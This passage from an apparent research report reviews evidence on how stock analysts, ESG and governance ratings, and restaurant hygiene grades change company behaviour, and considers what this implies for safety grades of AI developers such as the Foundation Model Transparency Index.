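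The method works only if a broker's exit affects a company through its analysts and in no other way. A broker that specialised in internet shares may have closed because internet companies were in trouble, in which case its exit was related to their condition. Comparing companies within the same industry and year reduces this problem. The choice of affected companies can also cause bias. He and Tian count a company as affected only if the closure reduced its total coverage by exactly one analyst. This leaves out companies that quickly attracted a replacement, which may have been the more promising ones.

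### Investment and the cost of capital

In *The Real Effects of Financial Shocks*, Derrien and Kecskés (2013) used brokerage closures and mergers to study how losing an analyst affects a company's investment. Companies that lost an analyst cut investment by 1.9% of total assets and outside financing by 2.0%, compared with similar companies that did not. For a company with $1 billion in assets, that is about $19 million less investment.

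Derrien and Kecskés attribute the fall to the cost of capital, the return that investors demand for their money. Managers know more about their company than investors do, so investors worry that it will sell them shares when its managers think the price is too high. Analysts narrow that gap. When a company loses an analyst, investors protect themselves by demanding a higher return, and some projects are no longer worth funding. For example, a company would fund a project expected to earn 9% if investors demanded 8%, but not if they demanded 10% after an analyst left, even though the project was just as good as before.

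If this explanation is right, the effect should be largest where investors have few other sources of information and the company depends on their money. Virginia Tech's *Investing* (2013) reports this pattern, with stronger effects among companies that were smaller, had fewer analysts covering them and found it harder to raise money.

Managers can waste money that investors supply too readily, so more investment is not always better. *Analyst coverage and the quality of corporate investment decisions*, by To, Navone and Wu, examines total factor productivity, which measures how much a company produces beyond what its capital and workforce would predict. A company can't raise this measure just by spending more. In 35,280 annual observations of US companies from 1991 to 2013, companies with more analysts were more productive. Brokerage exits also reduced productivity, but only at companies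 that had trouble raising money. Analysts seem to have helped those companies fund worthwhile projects. Analysts may also prevent bad investments. Chen, Harford and Lin (2014), in *Do Analysts Matter for Governance?*, find that managers make more value-destroying acquisitions after their company loses an analyst.

### Pressure for quick results

Research spending reduces profits now and may bring in nothing for years. A manager who is about to miss analysts' profit forecast can cut research to meet it, and outsiders will not notice the lost inventions for a long time. This is what He and Tian call the pressure hypothesis. Under their rival information hypothesis, analysts explain long-term projects to investors, so managers can fund them without hurting the share price.

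Evidence from the brokerage exits supported the pressure hypothesis. Annual patents fell by 0.81 from an average of 12.3 (6.6%) at companies that lost an analyst, and by 2.84 from an average of 14.4 (19.7%) at the matched companies. Losing an analyst therefore reduced the decline by an estimated 2.03 patents a year, or about 13 percentage points, but the companies that lost one still patented less than before.

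Patents fell in both groups because most of the exits took place between 1999 and 2001, when the dot-com bubble burst. This clustering weakens He and Tian's argument that a single unrelated event is unlikely to explain the result because they have many exits at different dates. Patenting had moved in parallel in the two groups for three years beforehand, but this cannot show that the crash would have hurt them equally.

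Two further results support the pressure hypothesis. The link between more analysts and fewer patents was about three times as strong when a company was just short of its forecast and could reach it by cutting research. The link was weaker when more of the shares belonged to long-term investors who study their companies closely, which fits the hypothesis because managers with patient owners have less to fear from one bad quarter.

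In a summary of the published paper, He and Tian (2013) warn against concluding that analysts harm shareholders, because some companies may have been spending too much on research. The estimate is also a net effect, so analysts could encourage innovation by informing investors but discourage it more through pressure.

In *Firms' Innovation Strategy under the Shadow of Analyst Coverage*, Guo, Pérez-Castrillo and Toldrà-Simats (2017) tried to separate the two effects. They studied 3,457 US companies between 1990 and 2012 and used accounting rules to predict where pressure would be strongest. A company must normally deduct research spending from profit at once, but it can record the purchase of another company as an asset. Managers under pressure should therefore cut their own research but have less reason to stop buying inventive companies or investing in start-ups. Companies with more analysts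 did cut their own research, and they invested more in start-ups and bought a larger number of innovative companies. The companies they bought were also more inventive. According to CFA Institute (2019), going from one analyst to two raised the number of patents the acquired companies produced a year later by 23.5%.

Guo and colleagues also found that analysts reduced patents overall, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for research spending, acquisitions and start-up investments. This does not refute He and Tian, because analysts change all three, so controlling for them removes part of the effect being measured. The result does show that analysts lead companies to buy more innovation from outside. A researcher who counted only in-house spending would mistake some of this shift for a loss of innovation.

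Evidence from China points the other way. In *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Innovation*, Wang, Liu and Luo (2025) found that Chinese companies affected by brokerage exits invested less in innovation and produced fewer and worse innovations. The harm came from losing analysts who had written about innovation in their reports. Such analysts can explain a company's research to investors, while those who cover only earnings mainly add pressure. This is a good reason not to treat all analysts as the same kind of monitor, although the subject of their reports may not explain the whole difference between the Chinese and American findings, since the two stock markets differ in many other ways.

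Wang and colleagues also used stacked difference-in-differences, a newer version of the method that deals with a problem that arises when brokers exit in different years. An ordinary regression over the whole period may compare a company that lost its analyst in 2000 with one that lost its analyst in 1997. Suppose that losing an analyst raises a company's yearly output by one patent in the first year, two in the second, three in the third, and so on. Between 1999 and 2000, both companies' output rises by one patent, the first company's because of its new loss and the second's because of its old one. This comparison would show no effect, although losing an analyst helped both companies. The stacked version builds a separate comparison for each exit and then combines them, which lets researchers exclude companies that are still reacting to an earlier exit. The matching that He and Tian used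 also avoids much of the problem. Exits affected 105 of their companies more than once, and they obtained similar results when they kept only the first exit for each company.

### Managers who switch tricks

Managers who want to report higher profits can adjust accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. This is called accrual manipulation. They can also change the business itself by cutting research, offering discounts to bring sales forward, or overproducing to lower the reported cost of each item. This is called real manipulation. An auditor can question an estimate, but it is hard to prove that a manager cut a research budget for a bad reason.

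Irani and Oesch studied both methods together, using 13 broker mergers between 1994 and 2005 that affected 1,266 companies. After their company lost an analyst, managers used more accrual manipulation and less real manipulation, mainly because they made smaller cuts to research and similar spending. Managers therefore seem to manipulate their accounts less and their businesses more when analysts are present. The switch was strongest at companies that already had few analysts, and at companies where accounting manipulation was easier because the rules allowed more discretion or the auditor was new.

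A researcher who measured only the accounts would have concluded that analysts make companies more honest, while one who measured only research budgets would have concluded that they do damage. Ordinary regressions would have misled both, because they show almost no link between the number of analysts and either kind of manipulation.

### Analysts with opinions

These studies all count analysts, but analysts also disagree about how companies should behave. Some favor heavy investment in factories and equipment, and others prefer generous dividends. Assessors of AI developers also have views, for example on how much testing a model needs. The closest parallel is therefore *Do Analysts' Preferences Affect Corporate Policies?* (2013), in which Degeorge, Derrien and colleagues ask whether companies change their policies when an analyst with particular preferences leaves.

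Analysts rarely state their tastes in a form that researchers can count, so Degeorge and colleagues inferred them from the companies that each analyst chose to follow. An analyst who repeatedly chose companies that spent more on equipment than others in the same industry and year counted as liking such spending. They left out the companies in the S&P 500 index, since analysts have little choice about covering those. They then estimated

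policy one year after departure − policy one year before = *a* + *b* × departed analyst's preference + controls + error.

If companies cater to their analysts, *b* should be negative, because a company should spend less on equipment after losing an analyst who favors equipment spending and more after losing one who opposes it.

The main sample contained 1,137 analysts who stopped publishing forecasts because they retired, died, were promoted or changed careers, and 4,182 companies they had covered. Companies moved away from the departed analyst's preferences on all ten policies the study examined, including equipment, acquisitions, debt, dividends and research. The shifts were small. When the departed analyst had fairly strong views (one standard deviation from the average), equipment spending moved by about 0.3% of total assets, or almost $10 million at an average company.

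Companies did more of a policy after losing an analyst who opposed it and less after losing one who supported it, by similar amounts. A recession might lead both analysts to leave the profession and companies to cut spending, but it would not explain this pattern because it would lower spending whatever the departed analyst had preferred. Extreme policies could also have drifted back towards the average on their own. To check for this, Degeorge and colleagues ran the same test two years before each departure and found no significant effect.

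A repeat of the main test used brokerage exits, which are a cleaner source of analyst departures but left only 60 analysts and 606 companies. Six of the ten policies still showed an effect at least weakly significant, but research spending no longer followed the pattern. The finding therefore looks fairly reliable for equipment and dividends and less so for research, the policy closest to safety work.

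Degeorge and colleagues suggest that managers follow an analyst's preferences to avoid public criticism, or because they fear the analyst will stop covering the company. Derrien and Kecskés found that losing coverage can make it harder to fund investment. Younger companies, which depend more on analysts to make them known to investors, followed their analysts' preferences more closely.

### Good works and toxic emissions

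Two studies are more relevant to safety spending because they examine conduct that affects people outside the company. *Causal Effect of Analyst Following on Corporate Social Responsibility* (Adhikari, 2016) finds that analyst coverage makes companies less socially responsible. *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Policies* (Jing, Keasey and colleagues, 2024) finds that it makes companies pollute less.

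| | Adhikari | Jing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2001 to 2011 | Brokerage exits from 1999 to 2011 |
| Outcome | Score from the rating firm KLD: strengths minus concerns on community, diversity, environment and human rights | Toxic chemicals that US plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency |
| After losing an analyst | Score rises | Emissions rise by about 13% of a standard deviation, and enforcement actions by 7.3% |
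| Where the effect is stronger | Companies with plenty of cash | Companies with few analysts, weak internal governance or less attention from regulators |
| Proposed explanation | Analysts stop managers spending shareholders' money on good causes | Analysts make misconduct easier to notice and more costly |

The 13% figure measures the increase against the usual spread between companies, which is large, so it does not mean that companies emitted 13% more. Plants report their own emissions, so if companies with fewer analysts also became less careful about reporting, the true increase was larger.

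The studies conflict partly because they use different measures, so both could be right about the same company. Jing and colleagues cite an earlier finding that companies' toxic emissions and KLD environmental scores have a correlation of only −0.17. KLD counts strengths as well as problems, so a company that started a volunteering programme and released more chemicals could end the year with a higher score. Adhikari also adds together scores for four subjects, so better scores on community and diversity could hide a worse one on the environment.

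A second possibility is that analysts judge spending by its effect on shareholders. Charitable donations may improve a manager's reputation but do little for shareholders. Adhikari's result fits this, since the effect appears mainly at companies with cash to spare. Pollution, by contrast, can bring fines, lawsuits and a lower share price, so an analyst who works for investors has a reason to ask about it. Jing and colleagues found that companies received fewer environmental questions on conference calls after an analyst left.

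This explanation is incomplete. Companies that lost an analyst also spent less on the environment in total, filed fewer green patents and became less likely to have a sustainability committee or to tie executives' pay to environmental goals. Yet a sustainability committee seems like the kind of discretionary good work that Adhikari expects to increase when analysts leave. Adhikari's two explanations, less spending and changes in how much of the company its chief executive owns, account for only about a fifth of the effect. Perhaps losing an analyst affects work that prevents a penalty differently from work that improves a company's image, and a committee can do either.

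Pollution may also have risen for financial reasons. If losing an analyst makes capital more expensive, a company will cut many kinds of investment, including filters and scrubbers. Jing and colleagues cite other research showing that companies short of money pollute more. The drop in questions and the weaker link between pay and environmental goals suggest that monitoring mattered too, because neither saves the company much money. The 13% rise probably reflects both weaker monitoring and tighter finances, and nobody has measured the two effects separately.

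Finally, one of the results could be a coincidence. Researchers have used brokerage exits to study investment, patents, executive pay, acquisitions, accounting, productivity, social responsibility and pollution, and Degeorge and colleagues alone tested ten policies. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In *Reusing Natural Experiments*, Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2022) simulated researchers testing 293 outcomes of a legal change that affected only ten of them. The researchers would find the ten real effects and about 25 false ones.

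Heath and colleagues recommend requiring stronger evidence each time researchers reuse an experiment. The usual threshold is a *t*-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty) of about 2. They would raise it to 2.5 after five earlier findings and to 3 after 20. When they applied similarly strict thresholds to studies of US state laws that hinder takeovers, only 28 of 73 significant findings survived. They did not run this check on studies of brokerage exits, so it is unknown how many of those findings would survive. The finding on investment deserves more confidence than the others because it came early and follows from analysts' job of informing investors. Social responsibility and pollution are further from that job, and the pollution study came out more than a decade after researchers began using the method.

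### What carries over to AI developers

These studies mostly observe companies that lose a monitor, but AI developers are gaining them, and the effects may differ in size. A company that built a careful reporting system while many analysts were watching may keep it after one leaves, so the effect of losing a monitor would understate the effect of gaining one. The effect also depends on how many monitors a company already has. A typical company in the main sample of Degeorge and colleagues had seven analysts, and losing one of seven is little guide to what happens when a company gains its first. In He and Tian's study, the effect was much larger at companies that lost their only analyst.

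He and Tian and Adhikari also have evidence that includes gains. They estimate how many analysts a company should have from the changing size of the brokers that cover it:

expected coverage = sum over brokers of (last year's coverage × broker's size this year ÷ its size last year).

If a broker grows from 50 analysts to 60, a company it covered with one analyst would now be expected to have 1.2 analysts from that broker. Brokers change size for their own reasons, so these changes in expected coverage can be used much like brokerage exits, except that they include gains as well as losses. Both studies reached the same conclusions using this method. But the calculation assumes that a gain and a loss of the same size have equal and opposite effects, so it cannot be used to test whether they do.

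#### Capability investment

Companies invest less when investors know less about them, which is the finding most relevant to spending on new models and data centres. An assessor that investors trust could make it cheaper for a developer to raise money, and the developer would probably use some of that money to build more capable models. The effect should be strongest for developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which need outside capital and have products that investors struggle to judge. It should be weak for Google, which can pay for much of its AI work from its other businesses. The 1.9% figure does not apply to AI developers, because it describes ordinary listed companies that lost an analyst whose whole job was to value their shares, and investors learn much less about future profits from a safety grade.

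If Anthropic goes public, as it has applied to do, stock analysts will start to cover it and set earnings targets. The American studies suggest that its managers would feel some pressure to trim research and would be freer to buy other companies. Safety research and research into new models would probably both reduce profit immediately, so a manager short of a target could cut either. The Chinese study suggests that analysts who understood the research might protect it.

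#### Safety spending

The evidence on safety spending is more indirect. Degeorge and colleagues show that companies lean towards the preferences of those who watch them, which supports the hope that a safety assessor would lead a developer to do more safety work. But companies want analysts to cover them and may pay more for capital if analysts stop, whereas a developer might be relieved to lose a critical safety grader. Managers have less reason to cater to a grader's opinion than to an analyst's unless customers, investors or regulators act on it.

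The studies of social responsibility and pollution suggest that assessors who work for investors would favour some kinds of safety work over others. A model that helps criminals can cost its developer money, so investors have a reason to ask about safeguards, as they do about toxic emissions. Shareholders see research into risks that would fall mostly on outsiders, or that may never materialise, as more like a donation. More scrutiny from investors could therefore increase spending on safeguards and reduce spending on this research. No study has tested this on AI developers, and the evidence from other industries comes from two papers that agree only if both are read in a particular way.

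Irani and Oesch's result also means that a study of safety spending needs figures for both the work that outside assessors examine and the work they don't see. If assessors examine only the models that a developer is about to release, managers could move staff to release testing from unseen work, such as monitoring the models that the company uses internally. Release testing would improve, but total safety spending might not change.

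## Evidence from governance ratings and other public grades of companies

Stock analysts mainly forecast profits, while other outside assessors grade how companies behave. Their ratings are much more like the Future of Life Institute's index, which also combines dozens of indicators into one letter or number. A governance rating covers how directors and executives run a company, for example whether the directors are independent of the chief executive and whether the company's rules block takeovers. An environmental, social and governance (ESG) rating also covers matters such as pollution and the treatment of workers.

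### How raters build and sell a grade

In *Rating the ratings*, Daines, Gow and Larcker (2010) compared four commercial ratings of American companies. A 2008 working paper of the same study describes how the raters made them. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) gathered about 64 facts about each company from public filings and questionnaires. It weighted each fact by how closely it had tracked companies' risk and past performance, then ranked more than 9,000 companies. GovernanceMetrics International had its researchers answer hundreds of questions with only "yes", "no" or "not disclosed". The Corporate Library relied on its analysts' judgement and gave grades from A to F. Audit Integrity searched companies' accounts for statistical patterns typical of fraud.

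Large investors were the main customers, and ISS claimed more than 1,700 of them. As a proxy adviser, it also advised them on how to vote at shareholder meetings. In a 2007 survey, company directors ranked ISS third among the groups that influenced their boards, behind institutional investors and stock analysts.

*The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2023) explains how the financial data company MSCI, one of the largest ESG raters, grades companies. For each of 37 issues, MSCI estimates how exposed a company is to a risk, such as stricter emissions rules, and how well its managers are handling it. It adds up the results, weighted by each issue's financial importance, and compares the total with those of other companies in the same industry. The final score runs from 0 to 10, and MSCI divides that range into seven equal bands from CCC to AAA.

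An MSCI grade therefore describes the risks to a company relative to its industry, not the harm the company does to other people. The grade can change even if the company does nothing, because its competitors improve or MSCI revises its view of which issues matter. Investors pay for ESG ratings, whereas companies pay for their own credit ratings, as Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) note in *Aggregate Confusion*.

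### Do the grades measure anything?

Governance raters advertised that their grades could warn investors of trouble. Daines and colleagues took the grades from the end of 2005 and checked whether they predicted five later outcomes: restatements (corrections to published accounts), shareholder lawsuits, operating profits, market value relative to assets, and share returns. ISS's rating, probably the best known, predicted almost nothing. The other three ratings predicted some outcomes better, but far less well than their makers claimed.

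The rating from GovernanceMetrics International was the best predictor of restatements, and companies with higher grades had fewer of them, but the working paper shows that this would have helped an investor little. Of 1,489 companies, 108 restated their accounts. A model that used only ordinary financial data flagged 98 companies as risky, and 11 of those restated. Adding the rating mostly made the model flag more companies. Correct warnings rose to 28, but false alarms rose from 87 to 212. The share of flagged companies that restated was about 12% with the rating and 11% without it.

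The four raters gave very different grades to the same companies on the same day. The ratings from ISS and GovernanceMetrics International had a correlation of 0.48. For the other five pairs, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.08, so knowing one grade was almost no help in guessing the other. ISS's grades also bore almost no relation to its own advice on how to vote. The raters' disagreement can't be explained by companies responding to their grades, although an effective grade could look like a bad forecast because a company that fixes its accounts after a low grade avoids a restatement.

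ESG raters agree more, though not much. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six raters' 2014 grades for 924 companies. The correlations between raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, against 0.99 for credit ratings. Of the three parts of the grade (environmental, social and governance), raters agreed least on governance, with an average correlation of 0.30.

To find out why, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices and lobbying, and estimated how much weight each rater gave to each category. Their estimates reproduced the published ratings with 79% to 99% accuracy, so they could calculate how much two ratings would still differ if, for example, the raters had used the same weights.

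| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One rater judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by the number of court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One rater includes lobbying and another leaves it out | 38% |
| Weight | Both include lobbying, but one thinks it matters more | 6% |

Agreeing on weights would therefore achieve little, although weights are the easiest thing to agree on. Part of the measurement problem is a halo effect, in which a company that a rater scores highly in one category tends to get high scores from the same rater in the others. After allowing for the company and the category, this effect accounted for 15% of the variation in category scores.

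Some parts of a rating can be informative even when the total isn't. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007) studied KLD, the rating firm whose scores Adhikari used. KLD's environmental "concerns", such as hazardous waste, summarised past pollution fairly well, and companies with more of them went on to pollute slightly more. Its "strengths", such as recycling, did not accurately predict pollution or violations. Bams and Kroft (2023) similarly find that high ESG ratings tend to go to companies that promise improvements, which do not happen even 15 years later.

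Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that the scores still contain useful information, especially about share returns. They oppose making all raters use one standard because it would lock in an imperfect measure and give companies a stable target to manipulate.

#### Why disagreement weakens the incentive

Let *V* be what a company would gain if every investor who cares about ESG ratings treated it as improved, *s* the share of those investors whose rater gives credit for the improvement, and *c* its cost. A company that cares only about money improves when

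*s* × *V* > *c*.

Suppose that better working conditions would cost a company $6 million and be worth $10 million if all the raters noticed them. If all the raters do notice, the company makes the change. If only raters used by 40% of the investors notice, the change is worth $4 million, so the company doesn't make it. Managers also have to decide before they know which raters will notice, and Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon expect these mixed signals to make companies invest too little.

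The damage is smaller when most of the audience uses the same rater. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel tested five ESG ratings and found that only MSCI's helped explain which shares American ESG funds held. For those funds, *s* is close to 1 if MSCI approves and close to 0 if it doesn't. A company then has a clear target, but it may satisfy MSCI while neglecting what MSCI overlooks.

### Do companies respond?

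The best evidence that ratings change companies' behavior comes from KLD. In 2001 it extended its ratings to the 1,000 largest American companies in a broad share index, and in 2003 to the next 2,000. KLD chose companies by size, not conduct, and they did not volunteer, which removes much of the selection problem.

Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, used this expansion to study how newly rated companies responded in their toxic emissions. They expected the strongest response from companies with poor ratings, particularly where improvement was cheap or would bring larger benefits. Poorly rated companies did cut their emissions more than unrated or better-rated companies, and the response was stronger in heavily regulated industries.

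Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, studied the same expansion but asked whether a company also reacts when KLD rates its competitors. Cutting emissions can be cheap. In their examples, an electronics company reduced its lead emissions by replacing a solder bath every 24 months instead of every 18, and a chemicals company sent supervisors round every four hours to look for leaks.

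The study covered 252 companies from 2000 to 2004. For each company, it measured the percentage of competitors that KLD rated, identifying competitors by how similarly companies described their products in official filings. It compared each company with itself over time as that percentage rose, so fixed differences between companies, such as location or culture, can't explain the result. On average, a one-percentage-point increase in the share of competitors rated was associated with 6.6% lower emissions the following year.

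The estimated response of unrated companies was close to zero overall, and chance could easily have produced it (*p* = 0.60). They cut emissions as KLD rated more of their competitors only in highly regulated industries. Companies with poor ratings responded strongly in competitive industries, where customers can easily switch, but showed no significant response in less competitive ones. Companies with neutral or better ratings responded in both.

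Sharkey and Bromley's results also cast some doubt on the idea that shame drives the response. Before they accounted for competitors, they found that rated companies had cut emissions by more than unrated ones, whether their ratings were poor or not. The estimated cut was, if anything, larger for companies with neutral or better ratings. Perhaps companies cut emissions because someone has started rating them, whatever the rating. The two studies don't independently confirm each other, because both rely on the same expansion by the same rater.

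The size of the effect is hard to believe, though its direction is more credible. If a company's emissions fall by 6.6% for each additional point of rated competitors, ten more points would roughly halve them. The same regression implies that emissions were already falling by about 40% a year for other reasons. The statistical method may explain these estimates. Sharkey and Bromley added one pound to each company's emissions and took the logarithm, which makes a fall from 10,000 pounds to zero count 13 times as much as a fall from 10 million pounds to 5 million. A few small polluters that stopped reporting any emissions could therefore have produced much of the result.

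#### A good grade that backfired

In the early 1990s KLD also rated companies on their charitable giving. It called companies generous if they gave away at least 1.5% of their pretax profits, and one of its founders hoped that other companies would give more to earn the label. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos report in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that companies below the threshold did not respond, while those that KLD called generous cut their giving by about a quarter, from just above 2% of profits to about 1.5%.

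The two groups' giving had differed for many years before the rating existed, so regression to the mean after a single lucky year does not explain the fall. Lewis and Carlos think the label embarrassed managers. The prevailing view at the time was that a company should maximise its value to shareholders, and the label publicised that it was giving their money away. Analysts and large investors later penalised companies with favourable ratings. Alternatively, managers may have learned where the threshold was and seen no reason to give more than it required. Under either explanation, the rating reduced the giving it was meant to encourage.

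#### What happens after an ESG downgrade

Berg, Heeb and Kölbel used 4,679 changes in MSCI's ratings of 3,665 American companies between 2013 and 2020 to test whether rating changes affect investors and, through them, companies. In theory, a downgrade makes ESG funds sell, which lowers the share price and makes it more expensive for the company to raise money. The company should then either invest less or reform to win the funds back.

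Rating changes affected investors, which is the first step in the chain. Two years after a downgrade, ESG funds owned 13.1% less of a company than they otherwise would have, and two years after an upgrade they owned 17.1% more. Share returns in the year after a downgrade were 2.37 percentage points lower than expected, while upgrades had a weaker positive effect. The funds took up to two years to adjust. Investors who had learned something new about a company would have traded at once, so the delay suggests that the funds were following their own rules about which shares they could hold.

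Neither rating upgrades nor downgrades had a detectable effect on companies' capital expenditure over the next two years. Companies also did not change their environmental or social practices. They changed only their governance, which improved after a downgrade and got worse after an upgrade. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel suggest that governance reforms may cost less and be less controversial than environmental or social ones.

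Even the governance result may not be a response by companies to their ratings. MSCI supplies the governance score, which helps determine the rating, so regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. Regression to the mean should also have appeared in the environmental and social scores, and it didn't. But raters agree least about governance, so the governance score may contain the most error and therefore regress the most.

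The lack of an effect on investment is less surprising given how little of each company the funds owned. In September 2020 they held about 0.03% of the average company, so a 13.1% cut was about four of every 100,000 shares. Sales that small can hardly explain why returns were more than 2 percentage points lower. Probably either other investors also reacted to the ratings, or the downgraded companies were already heading for a bad year.

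*The Power of ESG Labels* (Davani, 2024) uses regression discontinuity to compare companies whose underlying scores are almost identical but fall on opposite sides of a cutoff, so that one gets a better label than the other. The better label attracted more ESG investors among companies with high scores, but the worse label attracted more among companies with low scores, perhaps because some investors look for companies to reform. In both cases, managers came to believe that their capital was cheaper, although the cost implied by market prices did not change.

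### Does the response help?

Companies may respond to ratings in ways that help no one. Gwynne's *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance* reports that Ian Gow, one of the three researchers who tested the governance ratings, doubts that companies should bother to raise their grades. If a rating does not predict trouble, a company that spends money on improving its rating may be no safer.

Executive pay provides a direct test of whether outside evaluations change company decisions. From 2011, most large American companies had to let shareholders vote on executive pay. The votes were not binding, but a defeat was embarrassing, and many shareholders followed the recommendations of proxy advisers such as ISS. Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal (2015), in *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms*, found that these recommendations substantially affected the results. Many boards changed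 their pay plans before the vote, in ways that the advisers were known to favour.

Share prices fell on average when companies announced these changes. Larcker and colleagues concluded that the advisers had pushed boards into decisions that lost money for the shareholders the advice was supposed to serve. Prices could instead have fallen because investors took a rewrite of the pay plan just before a vote as a sign that the board expected trouble. But nothing in the study suggests that shareholders welcomed the changes.

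#### Letter grades in restaurant windows

For many years, Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades were the standard example of a successful public grade. In January 1998 the county began to convert inspectors' scores into letters, with an A for 90 points or more out of 100, and restaurants displayed them at the entrance. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that restaurants' revenue began to depend on their hygiene. Hospital admissions for foodborne illnesses fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Sharkey and Bromley cite the study among the evidence that ratings have a profound impact.

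Later research undermined the finding on health. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) used more data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the cards appeared. As the outbreak faded, admissions fell faster there than in the rest of the state. The researchers repeated the calculation for other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, and found the same apparent effect. Los Angeles would therefore have improved more than the rest of California even without the cards, which violates the parallel-trends assumption.

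The inspection scores may also be unreliable. An inspector who knows that a restaurant will lose customers if it scores 89 may raise the score to 90. In an earlier study, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and that in New York a restaurant's score on one inspection was a poor predictor of its score on the next. Restaurants in Los Angeles may well have become cleaner, since their owners had a strong reason to clean, but nobody has shown that the grade cards reduced hospitalizations.

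### When grades have moved companies

Three conditions seem to separate the grades that companies acted on from those they ignored: managers could tell what would raise the grade, somebody who saw it could reward or punish the company, and the remedy was cheap. Cost may matter so much partly because, as *Board reform versus profits* proposes, companies give public ratings a lower priority than their own profit targets.

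| Grade | Clear measure? | Audience able to act? | Cheap remedy? | What companies did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor KLD environmental rating | Partly | Investors, and customers in competitive industries | Often | Cut reported emissions |
| KLD's label for generous companies | Yes, 1.5% of profits | Yes, but many shareholders disliked the giving | Yes | Cut their giving |
| MSCI downgrade | No, a relative score on many issues | Weakly, since ESG funds own very little | Probably only in governance | Perhaps improved governance, but not environmental or social practice |
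| Proxy advisers' views on pay | Yes | Yes, through votes | Yes | Rewrote pay plans |
| Restaurant hygiene card | Yes | Yes, diners | Yes | Earned better inspection scores |

These conditions are a hypothesis drawn from comparing a handful of cases after the fact, and the studies did not test them. They also predict only whether companies will respond, not whether the response will be beneficial. The pay plans met all three conditions, yet the response appears to have cost shareholders money. The generous companies show that the audience must also want what the grade rewards.

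Ratings of AI developers partly meet the condition of a clear measure. A developer knows exactly how to earn points in Stanford's transparency index, but it can less easily predict how a new policy will affect its grade from the Future of Life Institute, whose panelists choose their own weights. These two ratings and the Artificial Analysis ranking also measure different things, so a developer could lead in one, trail in another, and advertise its best result. Even a clear measure may be a poor measure of safety, just as the governance ratings were a poor measure of trouble at companies.

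A developer can fix a poor grade easily if it only has to publish a policy, but not if it has to hold back a flagship model. If AI developers behave like the companies in these studies, grades should change what they publish well before they change what they release.

The comparison with AI safety grades is weakest on the audience. Diners avoid a dirty restaurant to protect themselves, but a business that buys access to a model bears little of the risk the model poses to everyone else, and has more reason to care about a grade for reliability or data protection. Governments can act on a poor safety grade, but they also have their own tests and reasons to intervene. Investors could punish a poor grade too. But if they see some safety research as a donation, they may take a top grade as a sign of waste, and managers could then respond as KLD's generous companies did.

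## Whether published grades have changed what AI developers do

An audit of face-analysis software comes closest to showing that a published result changed AI products. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether the person in a photograph is a man or a woman. The photographs showed members of parliament from three African and three European countries. No program misjudged more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but the worst misjudged 34.7% of the darker-skinned women.

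Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies the first audit had not named, Amazon and the smaller Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | First test (2017) | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
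| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The three named companies cut their average error rate from 30.0% to 7.5%, while the two unnamed companies still averaged 26.9%. But the first audit did not test Amazon and Kairos, so nobody knows how much they had improved in the meantime. If their average error rate in 2017 was *X*, the difference-in-differences estimate in percentage points is

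22.5 − (*X* − 26.9) = 49.4 − *X*.

If Amazon and Kairos started with a 30% error rate, like the named companies, the audit reduced errors by about 19 points, but if they started at 45%, it reduced them by only about 4. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so the estimated reduction is positive unless the two companies had been doing little better than guessing.

The researchers chose the companies instead of relying on volunteers and used the same photographs in both audits, which removes two common sources of error. However, the named companies knew which test they had failed, so their programs may have improved more on these photographs than on other faces. Amazon and Kairos may also have read the first audit and started fixing their own programs, which would make the estimate of the audit's effect too low.

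Few later ratings allow even this comparison. The five programs did the same narrow task, anyone could buy access to them, and each photograph had a right answer. A company could fix the fault by retraining one program. Ratings of today's AI developers mostly grade policies and documents, and they leave few similar unrated companies for comparison.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A company can score up to 100 points on Stanford's transparency index for what it discloses about its main AI model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes all three editions. The third was still the latest in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

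| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Indicators | 100 | The same 100 | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged |
| Who gathered the information | The index team | The companies | 7 companies, and the index team for the other 6 |

#### The rise in 2024

For the first edition, the index team searched for information that companies had already published. For the second, it asked companies to report on every indicator, and they could include information they had previously kept private. On average, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. If each of those disclosures earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41, slightly above the 2023 score.

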